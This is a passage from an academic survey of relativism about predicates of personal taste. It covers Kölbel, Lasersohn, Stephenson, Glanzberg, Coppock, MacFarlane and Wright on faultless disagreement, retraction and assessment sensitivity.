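He calls the point of evaluation appropriate to a person that person's perspective, and defines a perspective as a function that assigns truth values to propositions. The proposition that sushi is delicious might be true in A's perspective and false in B's. He then replaces (T), the premise that it is a mistake to believe something untrue, with:

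(TR) A person who believes a proposition makes a mistake if it is untrue in that person's own perspective.

Kölbel applies (TR) to every subject. For chairs and sums, the rules ensure that everyone's perspective agrees, so (TR) has the same effect as (T) and arithmetic doesn't become a matter of opinion.

(TR) blocks the proof that no disagreement is faultless. Suppose again that sushi is delicious. It still follows that it is not true that sushi isn't delicious (line 4). The original proof then used (T) to conclude that B, who believes that sushi isn't delicious, has made a mistake (line 5). Under (TR), B has made a mistake only if his belief is untrue in his own perspective, and we can't infer that from line 4. So line 5 doesn't follow, and the conclusion that A is mistaken (line 8) fails for the same reason. The Simple Deduction also breaks down at its fifth line. Both proofs still work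 for the restaurant bill, because an opinion about the bill that is untrue in one diner's perspective is untrue in the other's too.

On this view, A can also think that B's belief is false without accusing B of a mistake. A calls the belief false because it is false in A's perspective, but B only has to believe what is true in B's perspective. This meets Wright's requirement of Parity, which the intuitionist reply could not do.

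Kölbel distinguishes a person's perspective from her opinions. If they were the same, every belief would be true in the perspective of whoever held it, and nobody could be mistaken about anything. On his view, rules determine which perspective a person can possess. In his example, it is a mistake to believe that a food is tasty if it tends to cause in the believer a certain emotional response, D, which we can think of as disgust. Someone who responds to anchovies with D cannot possess a perspective in which anchovies are tasty. If she believes they are tasty because a critic she admires has praised them, she is mistaken by the standard of her own perspective.

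This is only a sample rule, and the theory needs many more. Bob, who forgot what Mai Zetterling looked like, can be wrong about her only if his perspective depends on how her face would strike him if he saw it again. But it isn't clear how far to take this. Sam, who is about to start a course in tasting apples, will give different verdicts after a month of training. Whether he is mistaken on the first day depends on whether his perspective already includes those later verdicts. The choice affects how many disputes about taste are faultless, because two people who differ now might agree after taking the same course.

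### A judge in the semantics

Lasersohn develops the idea within David Kaplan's semantic theory. In the formal version of that theory, the content of a sentence is a function from times and worlds to truth values. The context in which someone speaks supplies a time and a world, and the sentence is true in that context if its content yields "true" for them. Lasersohn adds an individual. Contents become functions from individuals, times and worlds to truth values, and a context c supplies a judge, J(c), as well as a time, T(c), and a world, W(c):

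A sentence is true in c if and only if its content yields "true" for J(c), T(c) and W(c).

The judge makes a difference only to some words. Which things are fun or tasty can vary from person to person, but Lasersohn stipulates that the same things contain pork, and the same people are doctors, for everyone.

The phrase "for Mary" makes a sentence's truth depend on Mary, whoever the judge is. "The ride is fun for Mary" is true relative to any individual, at a given time and world, if and only if "The ride is fun" is true relative to Mary at that time and world.

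Lasersohn defines contradiction much as one would if truth were not relative to judges. Two contents contradict each other if and only if they are not both true relative to any individual, time and world.

### John and Mary on the Giant Dipper

Lasersohn describes a model that contains only two people, John and Mary. In this model, the Giant Dipper, a wooden roller coaster in Santa Cruz, is fun relative to Mary at every time and in every world, and never fun relative to John. Since times and worlds make no difference here, we can leave them out of the table.

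| Sentence | Relative to John | Relative to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| The Giant Dipper is fun | false | true |
| The Giant Dipper is not fun | true | false |
| The Giant Dipper is fun for Mary | true | true |
| The Giant Dipper is fun for John | false | false |

Suppose Mary says "The Giant Dipper is fun" and we take her as the judge. The first row has "true" in her column, so what she says is true in that context. John says "The Giant Dipper is not fun", and with John as the judge this is also true, as the second row shows.

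The two contents contradict each other because there is no column in which the first two rows are both true. Each sentence is still true in the context where its speaker is the judge.

To work out whether "The Giant Dipper is fun for Mary" is true relative to John, we look up "The Giant Dipper is fun" in Mary's column. The entry is "true", so it is true relative to John that the ride is fun for Mary, even though he hates it. So "fun" and "fun for Mary" have different contents, although they apply to the same things whenever Mary is the judge. The model also explains why adding "for me" removes the disagreement. If Mary says that the ride is fun for her and John says that it isn't fun for him, both contents are true in both columns, so he hasn't contradicted her.

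Making truth relative to a person also helps explain why Yvonne, who says that the Big Dipper is fun, falls back on "fun for me" when Wendy objects. Yvonne's enjoyment supports both claims equally well. But the first is false relative to Wendy and the second is true relative to her, so Yvonne has retreated to a claim that Wendy can accept.

Lasersohn treats times differently from judges. If someone says "It is raining" at breakfast and someone else says "It isn't raining" at lunch, they don't disagree. To keep his theory from counting them as contradicting each other, Lasersohn puts a silent "now" in front of ordinary sentences, which ties each remark to the time it was made. A contextualist will ask why we shouldn't tie each remark to its speaker's tastes in the same way. Lasersohn has to answer that John and Mary seem to disagree, whereas the people at breakfast and lunch don't. So the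 case for leaving the judge open rests on that impression of disagreement.

### Whose taste counts

Lasersohn argues that if the judge were always the speaker, utterances would again be objectively true or false. John's remark that the ride isn't fun would be true for everybody, because John would be its judge no matter who evaluated it. So Lasersohn denies that the facts about a conversation determine a single judge. Instead, each remark has a separate context for every person, with that person as judge, even if they never hear the remark.

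When we evaluate a remark, we choose among these contexts by adopting a perspective. We usually adopt an autocentric perspective, taking ourselves as the judge for both our own remarks and other people's. We can also adopt what Lasersohn calls an acentric perspective, which has no judge, but then "Roller coasters are fun" has no truth value and we would not be justified in asserting it.

This makes it harder to say that John and Mary are both right. From each speaker's autocentric perspective, what the other says is false, and from an acentric perspective, neither remark is true. From any of these perspectives, we can say that each remark is true relative to its speaker, but we can't say without qualification that both are true. (TR) is useful here because it lets Mary say that John's opinion is false but not a mistake.

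In an exocentric perspective, the judge is someone other than the speaker. Suppose Mary asks John how his two-year-old son, Bill, liked the rides at the amusement park, and John answers that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was a little too scary. What he says about the merry-go-round is true if Bill enjoyed it, whatever John thought of it. If John wants Mary to come bowling and says "Come on! It'll be fun!", he is predicting that she will enjoy it. But according to Lasersohn, "Bowling is fun" only expresses John's own taste, which he may offer as evidence that Mary will enjoy it too. Questions normally concern the taste of the person being asked. If they are on a roller coaster and John asks Mary, "Is this fun?", he wants to know whether she is enjoying it.

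### Cat food and silent pronouns

In *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Stephenson keeps the judge but does not need exocentric perspectives. On Lasersohn's theory, when Sam watches his cat devour a new brand of food and says "Oh good, the new cat food is tasty", he asserts the usual content with the cat as judge.

Suppose Sue understands this, has tried a spoonful herself, and answers "No, it isn't!" because she found it revolting. Her answer is out of place. Stephenson observes that in such exchanges the speakers must either both have the same taster in mind or both speak for themselves. But on Lasersohn's theory the contents of the two remarks contradict each other whichever perspective each speaker adopts, so it isn't clear why Sue can't say "No".

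Stephenson proposes that "tasty" always relates a food to a taster. A speaker can name the taster, as in "tasty to Sue". Otherwise the sentence contains either a silent pronoun that refers to someone in particular or a special silent word that refers to the judge. Sam uses the silent pronoun, so his remark means that the food is tasty to the cat, and whether that is true doesn't depend on the judge. Sue's "No" was about her own taste, so she didn't contradict him.

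Words such as "might" support this division. "It might be raining" depends on what somebody knows, much as "It's tasty" depends on what somebody likes. But if Sam knows what is in his dog's bowl, he can't say "That might be table scraps" just because the dog seems to think so. Stephenson concludes that "might" can combine only with the silent word for the judge, whereas "tasty" can also take a silent pronoun.

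She also describes what people are doing when they argue about taste. Following Robert Stalnaker, she treats an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, the claims that the people in a conversation jointly accept. Sam may assert that a cake is tasty if it is tasty with him as judge. But the judge for the common ground is the whole group, so his proposal can succeed only if the cake is tasty to everyone. When Sue says that the cake tastes terrible, both are entitled to their assertions, but neither claim can be added to the common ground.

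This is more informative than Lasersohn's own answer, that the two claims cannot fit into one coherent perspective and that such disagreements are in some sense "without substance". But it doesn't explain why Sam would keep arguing once Sue has said she dislikes the cake, since he can then only hope to change her tastes. It also doesn't cover people who have opposite opinions about the cake and never talk to each other, since they have no common ground to add to.

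### Whether relativism differs from contextualism

Stephenson's use of a hidden place for the taster, which is a contextualist device, raises the question of how much contextualism and relativism differ. Stojanovic (2007), in *Talking about taste*, argues that they are little more than notational variants. For any sentence about taste, if the same person fills the hidden place in the contextualist's version and serves as judge in the relativist's, the two theories predict the same truth value. With Mary in both roles, "The Giant Dipper is fun" is true on both theories, and with John it is false on both.

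Glanzberg (2022), himself a contextualist, replies in *Judges, Experiencers, and Taste* that the dispute isn't merely about notation. Relativists claim that the judge can vary while the context stays the same. Suppose Mary says that the ride is fun, meaning to speak for herself. For a contextualist, this fills the hidden place with Mary, and anyone who evaluates her remark must ask whether Mary enjoys the ride. A relativist allows John to evaluate the same remark with himself as judge. So Stojanovic is right that the theories agree once the person is chosen, but they disagree about whether someone else evaluating the remark may choose a different person.

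Grammar may provide further evidence, though Lasersohn's 2005 findings point both ways. "Everybody has a hobby which is fun" can mean that each person has a hobby that is fun for that person, which is easy to explain if "fun" contains a hidden pronoun. But "Whom did the fact that the ride wasn't fun upset?" can ask who was upset at not enjoying the ride, and that meaning is harder to hear if we say "wasn't fun for him" aloud. If the original question contained a silent "for him", the meaning should be just as hard to hear there. *Relative truth, speaker commitment, and control of implicit arguments* (2009) defends relativism without relying on faultless disagreement. Lasersohn argues there that relativists can predict what taste words mean in certain attitude reports and certain sentences with presuppositions, while those who posit hidden indexicals need a special rule.

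Stojanovic doesn't think any disagreement is faultless, and in *Talking about Taste* she adds that relativism couldn't explain faultless disagreement even if it existed. One reason to agree with her is that John and Mary presumably know how their own words work. If they know that "fun" is true or false only relative to a judge, and that each is speaking as their own judge, it's hard to see what John is objecting to when he says "No".

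### How far relative truth would spread

Glanzberg (2007), in *Context, Content, and Relativism*, offers a contextualist account that treats "tasty" like "tall". On an analysis by the linguist Christopher Kennedy, "John is tall" means that John's height exceeds a standard supplied by the context, which is lower when we are discussing jockeys than when we are discussing basketball players. Glanzberg adds a class of people, E, whose experience determines how tasty a food is:

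tasty_E(chili) > s(tasty_E)

In words, the chili's degree of tastiness, as experienced by E, exceeds the standard s. If John and Mary are talking to each other, the context normally supplies the same E and s for both, so one asserts what the other denies. If they are thinking about food in separate rooms, E may differ between them, so they may not disagree.

E can be a broad class, such as people who like fairground rides. Glanzberg doesn't assume that something is fun for E only if it is fun for every member or for most of them, so Mary's dislike of a roller coaster doesn't automatically refute John. But he accepts that if they really disagree, one of them is wrong, and he regards faultless disagreement as absurd. He admits that he can't say in detail how the context determines E, the standard, or the way E's experiences combine, but he points out that nobody can say in detail how the context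 sets the standard for "tall" either.

The philosopher Mark Richard draws the opposite lesson from such words. In his example, Mary has won a million dollars, and Didi says that she is rich while Naomi says that she isn't. Didi and Naomi are in different conversations, but both compare Mary with other New Yorkers. Richard argues that people can negotiate how much money makes someone rich, so the context doesn't fix the standard, and the truth of "Mary is rich" must be relative to a person.

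Glanzberg objects that this reasoning would make truth relative to almost everything. If I say "Every philosopher is smart", I probably mean every philosopher at this conference or in my department, and we can negotiate about whether someone on the fringes counts. Identifying the judge wouldn't settle that, so by Richard's reasoning truth would also have to be relative to a set of philosophers. "Might" and possessives would make it relative to still more things. Semanticists had faced this problem in the early 1970s, when Max Cresswell mocked theories that listed every relevant feature of the context by observing that "Just fetch your Jim another pint" would require an entry for previous drinks.

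This is a strong objection to Richard, but it applies less directly to Lasersohn, who told Glanzberg that he was motivated by disagreement, not by doubts about what context can do. Lasersohn means his analysis for cases where two speakers seem to contradict each other and no objective facts could decide between them. A dispute about which philosophers I meant isn't usually like that, because my intentions largely settle it. "Rich" and "tall" are harder to exclude, since Didi and Naomi may agree about all the relevant facts. A relativist could accept the result for these words without accepting it for every word that depends on context.

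### Outlooks instead of judges

Coppock (2017), in *Outlook-based semantics*, is also a relativist, but she argues that adding a judge doesn't explain why John and Mary disagree. Lasersohn's own account of belief shows the problem. He says that if John takes an autocentric perspective, whether he believes a content depends only on how things stand in the John column. So John believes that the Giant Dipper isn't fun exactly when he believes that it isn't fun for John, and Mary believes that it is fun exactly when she believes that it is fun for Mary. The contents of their beliefs contradict each other, but the ride can be fun for Mary and not fun for John.

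Coppock removes the judge and replaces possible worlds with outlooks. An outlook settles all the facts, as a possible world does, and also all matters of opinion, so many outlooks can match the same world. John and Mary may agree about every fact, including who enjoyed the Giant Dipper, and these facts fit some outlooks in which the ride is fun and others in which it isn't. A proposition is objective if, for every world, it has the same truth value in all the outlooks that match that world, and discretionary otherwise.

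She represents a person's state of mind by the set of outlooks that the person leaves open. Someone undecided about the soup leaves open some outlooks in which it is tasty and some in which it isn't. Indecision is harder to represent in Kölbel's theory, which gives each person a single perspective. Two people disagree about a proposition if it is true in every outlook that one of them leaves open and in none that the other does. Mary leaves open only outlooks in which the ride is fun, and John only outlooks in which it isn't, so they disagree even if they never speak.

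Coppock also finds a sign of the difference between fact and opinion in Swedish. The verb *tycka*, "to be of the opinion that", combines naturally with claims that school food is tasty or that something is morally wrong. It doesn't combine with claims that someone is a doctor, that today is Tuesday, that I am going to win or that God exists. For those, speakers use *tro*, "to believe". Lasersohn had doubted that any simple linguistic test would pick out the subjective words. But *tycka* shows how Swedish speakers treat a subject, and they may be wrong to treat it that way, as Coppock recognises in the case of morals. The test also applies to whole claims more than to single words. In English, one can say that Kim considers Crimea part of Russia, but it is odd to say that Kim considers Burgundy part of France, although "part of" means the same in both.

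On this theory, a speaker is at fault if what she says is false in every outlook that matches the actual facts. If John isn't a linguist, "John is a sexy linguist" is false in all of them, so anyone who says it is at fault. If he is a linguist, people can disagree faultlessly about whether he is a sexy one.

Simple claims about taste cause more trouble. Coppock assumes that the facts never settle whether something is tasty, so nobody can be at fault for saying that the chili is tasty or that it isn't. She notes that on her theory, unlike Kölbel's, people cannot believe something that is untrue in their own perspective. Someone who is disgusted by anchovies but believes they are tasty because a critic said so has made a mistake according to Kölbel, but not by Coppock's definition. To count this as a mistake, Coppock would need a further rule connecting people's outlooks to what they enjoy.

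## MacFarlane's relativism and whether taste disputes are faultless

Coppock would need a further rule to connect what people may say about food with what they enjoy, and MacFarlane builds his theory around such rules. He begins with two habits that are hard to explain together. We call a food tasty when we enjoy it, and if our tastes change, we take back what we used to say about it. If the truth of a remark about food were settled for good when it was made, it would have to depend on the speaker's tastes at the time to explain the first habit, and on tastes she hadn't acquired yet to explain the second. MacFarlane concludes that the truth of such a remark is never settled for good, because it depends on the tastes of whoever is evaluating it.

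### Contexts of use and contexts of assessment

A context of use is a situation in which someone might use a sentence, and a context of assessment is a situation in which someone might evaluate a use of it. Both consist of a person at a certain time in a certain world, so the same situation can serve as either. A remark has one context of use, but anybody can evaluate it at any time, so it has no single context of assessment. The speaker's intentions don't make any one context of assessment the correct one.

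MacFarlane illustrates the difference with an invented word, "noy". "Now" picks out the time at which someone speaks, while "noy" picks out the time at which someone evaluates the remark. Suppose Jim is hungry at noon but not at two o'clock. If I say at noon "Jim is hungry now", my remark is true whether we evaluate it at noon or at two. If I say at noon "Jim is hungry noy", it is true as assessed at noon and false as assessed at two.

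MacFarlane admits that "noy" is a silly word, but we can see how it would work. He calls an expression assessment-sensitive if what it applies to, or whether it is true, depends on the context of assessment. A relativist about English, in his sense, holds that some English expressions are assessment-sensitive. He thinks that "tasty" is one of them, along with "knows", "might", "ought" and claims about the future. For taste, the proposal comes to this:

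The proposition that licorice is tasty is true as used in context c₁ and assessed from context c₂ if and only if the flavour licorice has in c₁ is pleasing to the tastes the assessor has in c₂.

Making truth relative to tastes isn't enough for relativism in this sense. MacFarlane shows this with the example of "That painting is beautiful", supposing that it is true by some aesthetic standards and false by others. We still have to decide whose standard determines whether a particular remark is true. If we choose God's standard, beauty is objective. If we choose the speaker's, each remark about beauty is true or false once and for all. The same remark can be true for one evaluator and false for another only if we choose the standard of whoever is evaluating it.

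Philosophers since Plato have objected that relativism refutes itself, because someone who says that all truth is relative seems to be claiming that this is true for everybody. MacFarlane isn't committed to all truth being relative. He can say that remarks about taste are true only relative to an assessor, and that this claim is true for everybody because it isn't itself a remark about taste. But he still has to explain what people are doing when they assert something they don't take to be true for everybody.

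### Licorice at five and at thirty

At five, Nora loves licorice and says "Licorice is tasty". At thirty she can't stand it, although the recipe hasn't changed. Objectivists, contextualists, nonindexical contextualists and relativists each describe her case differently.

| Theory | What Nora asserted at five | Was she right to assert it? | Must she take it back at thirty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | Licorice is tasty | Only if licorice is objectively tasty | Only if it isn't |
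| Contextualism | Licorice is tasty to Nora at five | Yes | No |
| Nonindexical contextualism | Licorice is tasty | Yes | No |
| Relativism | Licorice is tasty | Yes | Yes |

A nonindexical contextualist agrees with the relativist that Nora asserted at five exactly what she denies at thirty. But he thinks the tastes she had when she spoke determine whether her assertion was correct. So at thirty she should say that licorice isn't tasty, and even that the proposition she once asserted is false, but she has no reason to withdraw the assertion, because she liked licorice when she made it. The relativist evaluates the old assertion by the tastes Nora has now, and by those it is untrue, so she has to take it back.

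MacFarlane compares nonindexical contextualism to the view that "Socrates is sitting" expresses the same proposition all day, true at some times and false at others. Philosophers who hold the latter view still count a remark made at two o'clock as true after Socrates stands up at three, because its truth depends on whether he was sitting at two. In the same way, we can make the truth of "Licorice is tasty" relative to tastes and still say that each person's remark is true or false once and for all.

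This is why MacFarlane thinks that making truth relative to perspectives or judges, as Kölbel and Lasersohn do, isn't enough for relativism. He finds Kölbel hard to classify as either a relativist or a nonindexical contextualist, because Kölbel doesn't say whether the speaker's perspective or the evaluator's determines the truth of an assertion. He thinks it would be misleading to call Lasersohn a nonindexical contextualist, because Lasersohn lets the person who evaluates a remark help to settle who its judge is.

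Wright isn't convinced that the word "relativism" belongs only to MacFarlane's view. In Wright's *Assessment-Sensitivity: The Manifestation Challenge* (2016), Tim loves stewed rhubarb, and Paul dislikes it but flatters Tim by insincerely agreeing that it is delicious. A nonindexical contextualist will say that the same proposition is true when Tim asserts it and false when Paul does. Wright suggests that this may be enough to count as relativism. MacFarlane doesn't insist on the label, but he thinks that nonindexical contextualism and his own view lead to different ways of using language.

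Relativism also explains why contextualism is tempting. "If licorice is tasty to me, it's tasty" seems impossible to deny, which suggests that "tasty" just means "tasty to me", as contextualists hold. On MacFarlane's view, the sentence is always true as assessed by the speaker when she says it, but it can be false as assessed later. Suppose Nora said it at five, when she liked licorice, and dislikes licorice at thirty. As assessed by Nora at thirty, what she said is false, because licorice was tasty to her at five but isn't tasty. So the two halves of the sentence differ in meaning.

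### Rules for asserting, rejecting and retracting

We could know which remarks are "true as used in c₁ and assessed from c₂" without knowing what this has to do with truth. To explain the connection, MacFarlane borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's comparison of truth to winning. A Martian could learn which arrangements of chess pieces count as a win for White and still think that White is trying to avoid them. The Martian would have a correct definition of winning without understanding what winning is. Similarly, a Martian who knew when English sentences are true, but thought that speakers try not to say true ones, could not understand what anybody was saying.

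To explain truth, then, we also have to say how it guides what people do. MacFarlane starts with a rule that he treats as part of what makes something an assertion:

(Truth Rule) Someone in context c should assert p only if p is true at c.

Someone can break this rule and still make an assertion, just as a chess player can castle illegally and still be playing chess. But an utterance to which the rule did not apply would not be an assertion.

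The relativist has to add an assessor to the rule. She might say that whether Nora may call licorice tasty is itself relative to an assessor, but this explains one puzzling kind of relativity by another. If she required truth as assessed from every possible context, nobody could ever call food tasty, since there could always be somebody who disliked it. If truth as assessed from at least one context were enough, people could call almost anything tasty. The natural choice is the context that the speaker is in:

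Under the Reflexive Truth Rule, an agent may assert that p at context c₁ only if p is true as used at c₁ and assessed from c₁.

This rule permits Nora to call licorice tasty at five and forbids it at thirty. But a nonindexical contextualist reaches the same verdicts, because under this rule the assessor is always the speaker. As Wright points out, no rule for assertion alone could separate the two theories, since speakers can only follow a rule that refers to the situation they are in when they speak.

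So MacFarlane adds a rule about what people must do with assertions they have already made:

(Retraction Rule) Someone in context c₂ must retract an assertion of p that she made at c₁ if p is not true as used at c₁ and assessed from c₂.

To retract an assertion is to withdraw it, as one might withdraw a question or revoke a promise. Nora's old assertion is untrue as assessed from her context at thirty, so the rule requires her to retract it. In *Review of Assessment Sensitivity*, Ninan sets out the rule a contextualist would use instead, which requires someone to retract an assertion only if it was untrue in the context in which she made it. Nora's was true in that context, so under this rule she can let it stand.

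A speaker can retract an assertion without admitting that she was wrong to make it. In *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane gives the example of someone who says before a birth that the baby might be a boy. Once a girl has been born, he thinks, the speaker should take this back, although saying it was not improper at the time. Similarly, Nora broke no rule at five, and her later retraction doesn't show that she did.

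For MacFarlane, a listener may also reject a speaker's claim when it is untrue as assessed from the listener's own context. So someone who hates licorice may answer "No, it isn't" to a child who loves it and calls it tasty. In *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright*, MacFarlane defends this practice against the philosopher Diana Raffman, who thinks the answer would be inappropriate. He grants that it might be rude or start a pointless argument. But he argues that "Licorice is tasty" can't just mean "Licorice is tasty to me", because then someone who finds it disgusting could reply "Yes, that's true", which she can't.

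Rejection is a poor way to distinguish relativism from nonindexical contextualism. Both allow someone who hates licorice to answer a child's "Licorice is tasty" with "That's false", since on both views the proposition is false relative to her tastes. We can't tell from her words alone whether she is only denying the proposition or also claiming that the child's assertion was inaccurate. Retraction is a better test, because only the relativist requires a person whose tastes have changed to withdraw an assertion that was correct by her tastes when she made it.

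### Grades of disagreement

Because the theories share so much, MacFarlane distinguishes several grades of disagreement and asks which of them each theory allows, rather than asking only whether people disagree about taste.

The weakest kind of disagreement is noncotenability, in which one person could not adopt the other's attitude without changing her mind. If Ann believes that the bakery is open and Ben believes that it is closed, Ben can't add Ann's belief to his own and remain consistent. But attitudes can be noncotenable when people don't seem to disagree. Suppose that "Socrates is sitting" expresses a proposition that is neutral about time. Ann accepts it at two o'clock, when he is sitting, and Ben rejects it at three, when he is standing. At three, Ben can't accept the proposition without changing his mind. But Ann was right about two o'clock and Ben is right about three, and nobody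 would say that they disagree.

Preclusion of joint satisfaction occurs when two people can't both get what they want. For example, two friends might share a pizza when one wants anchovies all over it and the other wants none. This can happen even when people's attitudes are alike, as when two children each want the last piece of licorice. Charles Stevenson's disagreement in attitude is a practical conflict of this kind, and contextualists and expressivists can both appeal to it. But someone who loves licorice and someone who hates it can both be satisfied if the one who loves it eats the whole bag. They still disagree about whether licorice is tasty, so a clash of desires doesn't explain every dispute about taste.

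The next grade is preclusion of joint accuracy. MacFarlane also makes accuracy relative to an assessor. A belief or assertion is accurate, as assessed from a context, if its content is true as assessed from that context. Two people disagree in this stronger sense if there is no context from which both of their opinions are accurate. Suppose Nora says that licorice isn't tasty, and her friend Leo, who loves it, says that it is. By Nora's tastes only her assertion is accurate, by Leo's only his is, and by anyone else's at most one is. By contrast, Ann and Ben's opinions about Socrates are both accurate, whoever evaluates them.

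The strongest grade is preclusion of joint reflexive accuracy, which means that two people's opinions can't both be accurate when each is evaluated from its holder's own context. Two diners who give different figures for a 12 percent tip on the same bill disagree in this sense, because arithmetic doesn't vary from one diner to the other. Nora and Leo don't, since each opinion is accurate by the tastes of the person who holds it.

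For MacFarlane, then, disputes of taste preclude joint accuracy but not joint reflexive accuracy. Objectivists think they preclude both. Nonindexical contextualists find only noncotenability, because they think Nora's and Leo's assertions are both accurate, whoever evaluates them. Ordinary contextualists don't find even noncotenability between the beliefs Nora and Leo express, since Leo can consistently accept that licorice isn't tasty to Nora.

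It is hard to tell from what people say which grade of disagreement they have in mind. Nora's "No, it isn't" fits noncotenability and preclusion of joint accuracy equally well. According to Ninan, MacFarlane believes that relativism explains disagreement better than nonindexical contextualism does, but he doesn't seem to put much weight on this and relies more on retraction.

It is also unclear why people would bother to disagree in this way. MacFarlane quotes Friederike Moltmann, who points out that a speaker who understands relativist semantics knows that others will evaluate her remark by their own tastes. Nora and Leo both know that her claim is true only by her tastes, so why should either of them mind? The grades of disagreement show that their opinions conflict, but don't explain why the conflict matters to them.

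### Senses of fault

"Fault" also has several senses. MacFarlane distinguishes opinions that are unwarranted, untrue, or inaccurate, and those that break the rules governing belief and assertion. Whether Nora and Leo disagree faultlessly depends on which sense we mean.

An opinion is unwarranted if the person lacks good grounds for it, which is close to what Wright calls procedural fault. Nora and Leo have both tasted licorice and paid attention to it, so both opinions are warranted. But in this respect their disagreement is no different from one between two detectives who have different evidence and suspect different people, and we don't need relativism to explain why both detectives are blameless.

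If a fault is an untruth, neither Nora nor Leo can say that their disagreement is faultless. MacFarlane keeps the ordinary word "true" alongside his technical notion, and the ordinary word obeys (ES), the schema in Kölbel's proof. So if Leo thinks that licorice is tasty, he has to say that Nora's opinion isn't true, and Nora has to say the same about his. A bystander can't call both opinions true either, because he would be saying that licorice both is and isn't tasty.

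If a fault is an inaccuracy, the result is the same. The dispute precludes joint accuracy, which means that no assessor can find both opinions accurate. A nonindexical contextualist can say that both are accurate, but only by denying that the dispute precludes joint accuracy.

The remaining sense of "fault" is breaking a rule. Under the Reflexive Truth Rule, a person may assert only what is true by her own tastes at the time, and Nora and Leo both comply. If the same standard applies to belief, both beliefs are permissible too. Their dispute is therefore faultless in this sense, even though it precludes joint accuracy. The detectives' dispute is not faultless in this sense. If the butler did it, the detective who suspects the gardener has broken the rule, however good his evidence was, because his assertion is untrue as assessed from his own context as well as from everyone else's.

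A speaker can also have good grounds for an assertion and still break the Reflexive Truth Rule. Suppose Leo thinks he remembers loving licorice and calls it tasty, but he has confused it with another sweet and would hate licorice if he tried it. He may be warranted in what he says, but it is untrue by his own tastes, so he breaks the rule.

The proof that no disagreement is faultless relies on the premise that it is a mistake to believe something untrue. If "mistake" just means an untrue belief, MacFarlane can accept the premise, but then he has to accept the conclusion. If it means breaking a rule, he can reject the premise, because Nora's belief is untrue as assessed by Leo but breaks no rule. Kölbel's revised norm, on which people should believe only what is true in their own perspective, also permits Nora's belief. So MacFarlane agrees with Kölbel about when an opinion is permissible,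 but adds the retraction rule.

### Whether each party must call the other mistaken

Mark Richard and Paul Boghossian both object that people who disagree about taste must each regard the other as mistaken, even if truth is relative. If Leo says that licorice is tasty, he must also say that this is true. He knows that Nora believes licorice isn't tasty, so he must say that her belief is false, and someone with a false belief is surely mistaken. Nora can reason about Leo in the same way. So neither of them can call the dispute faultless, even if each opinion is true relative to the person who holds it.

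MacFarlane can accept each step up to the conclusion that Nora's belief is false, since on his account of the ordinary word "true", Leo may say this. But he can deny that Nora has therefore done something she shouldn't have. Leo evaluates her belief by his tastes, but the rules for asserting and retracting require her to consult her own, so his verdict doesn't oblige her to change her mind or take anything back. In the restaurant bill case, by contrast, a figure that is false as assessed by one diner is also false as assessed by the diner who gave it, so he must withdraw it.

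This answers the objection if "mistaken" means that somebody has broken a rule. But Richard and Boghossian could reply that people who call a dispute a matter of taste mean that neither person has got anything wrong, and Leo can't sincerely say this about Nora. On MacFarlane's view, he can say only that her belief is false but she is entitled to it. Wright's proposal that an opinion about food can be false without any fault has the same problem.

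### Wright's dilemma

In Wright's rhubarb example, Tim says that stewed rhubarb is delicious, Paul says that it isn't, and a bystander wants to say that neither has made a mistake. If the assessor's tastes determine whether their assertions are true, the bystander has to evaluate both by his own tastes, which can't make both true. So the assessor version of relativism seems unable to treat the dispute as faultless.

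If instead the speakers' own tastes determine whether their claims are true, the bystander can say that both men speak truly. Wright thinks this view, nonindexical contextualism, may at first seem fairly close to the everyday relativist idea of "your truth" and "my truth". But it is hard to see what Tim and Paul then disagree about. Tim can accept that Paul's assertion is correct without doubting his own, so the dispute doesn't meet Wright's requirement of Genuine Disagreement.

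MacFarlane can answer by combining his grades of disagreement with his senses of fault. The bystander can't say that both opinions are accurate, which makes the disagreement more than a difference in the two men's reactions. But he can say that both were permitted to make their assertions, because each assertion is true by the tastes of the man who made it. On this account, the assessor version keeps disagreement and one kind of faultlessness.

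The answer works as a description of the theory, but the bystander may have no ordinary words for the distinction it draws. He has to say that Paul's assertion is false and yet permitted by a standard of truth, which is more than saying that Paul had good reasons for it. Wright argues that MacFarlane can't assume that ordinary speakers have a word for this kind of correctness. If they don't, MacFarlane has to show that their use of the word "true" reveals it.

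### The manifestation challenge

Wright's manifestation challenge is to say what in people's ordinary use of language would show that truth depends on the assessor, if their only word for truth were plain "true". MacFarlane answers by pointing to retraction. People assert things that are correct by their present tastes, then take them back when their tastes change.

Wright replies that people also retract claims about matters of fact. A detective who accused the gardener on good evidence will take the accusation back when the butler confesses. He was justified, but the evidence misled him. If claims about taste are assessment-sensitive, Nora should be able to take back what she said at five without thinking that anything misled her. So her retraction isn't enough to show assessment-sensitivity. The way she retracts the claim must also show that she sees nothing wrong with her earlier grounds,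 and Wright doesn't see what in ordinary speech could show this.

He also doubts that every example of retraction is evidence against contextualism. In one of his cases, a hiker on a misty ridge on Skye says that a peak ahead could be the summit, and learns from the map that evening that the summit isn't visible from where she stood. She may take back her remark because the new information undermines her reason for making it, and a contextualist can explain that. The licorice case is harder to explain this way. Nora called licorice tasty because she enjoyed it, and nothing that happened later undermines that reason.

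Wright also objects that objectivists predict much the same retractions. If licorice was never tasty, Nora should withdraw her childhood remark when she finds this out. Wright thinks MacFarlane can prefer relativism only because he has already decided that there are no objective facts about taste, which is a claim about metaphysics, not language.

MacFarlane denies that he relies on any such claim. Even if there were no objective property of being tasty, people could still talk as if there were one. His argument against objectivism is that we don't talk that way, since we confidently go on calling food tasty even when we know that others disagree or we expect our own tastes to change.

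This suggests a better answer to the manifestation challenge than retraction alone. A contextualist would expect people to call food tasty with confidence and let the remark stand when their tastes change. An objectivist would expect them to retract the remark, but also to be more cautious about making it. If people are confident despite known disagreement and still retract, neither theory fits them well. So the evidence for assessment sensitivity would be the combination of confidence and retraction, and Nora would not need special words to say that nothing had misled her.

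Wright's own minimalism, on which defeaters determine when we must take back a remark about taste, can also explain the combination. Wright asks what a special notion of truth could add to a detailed account of when people may make such remarks and when they must withdraw them, a plausible account of what the practice is for, and an ordinary theory of how word meanings combine into sentence meanings.

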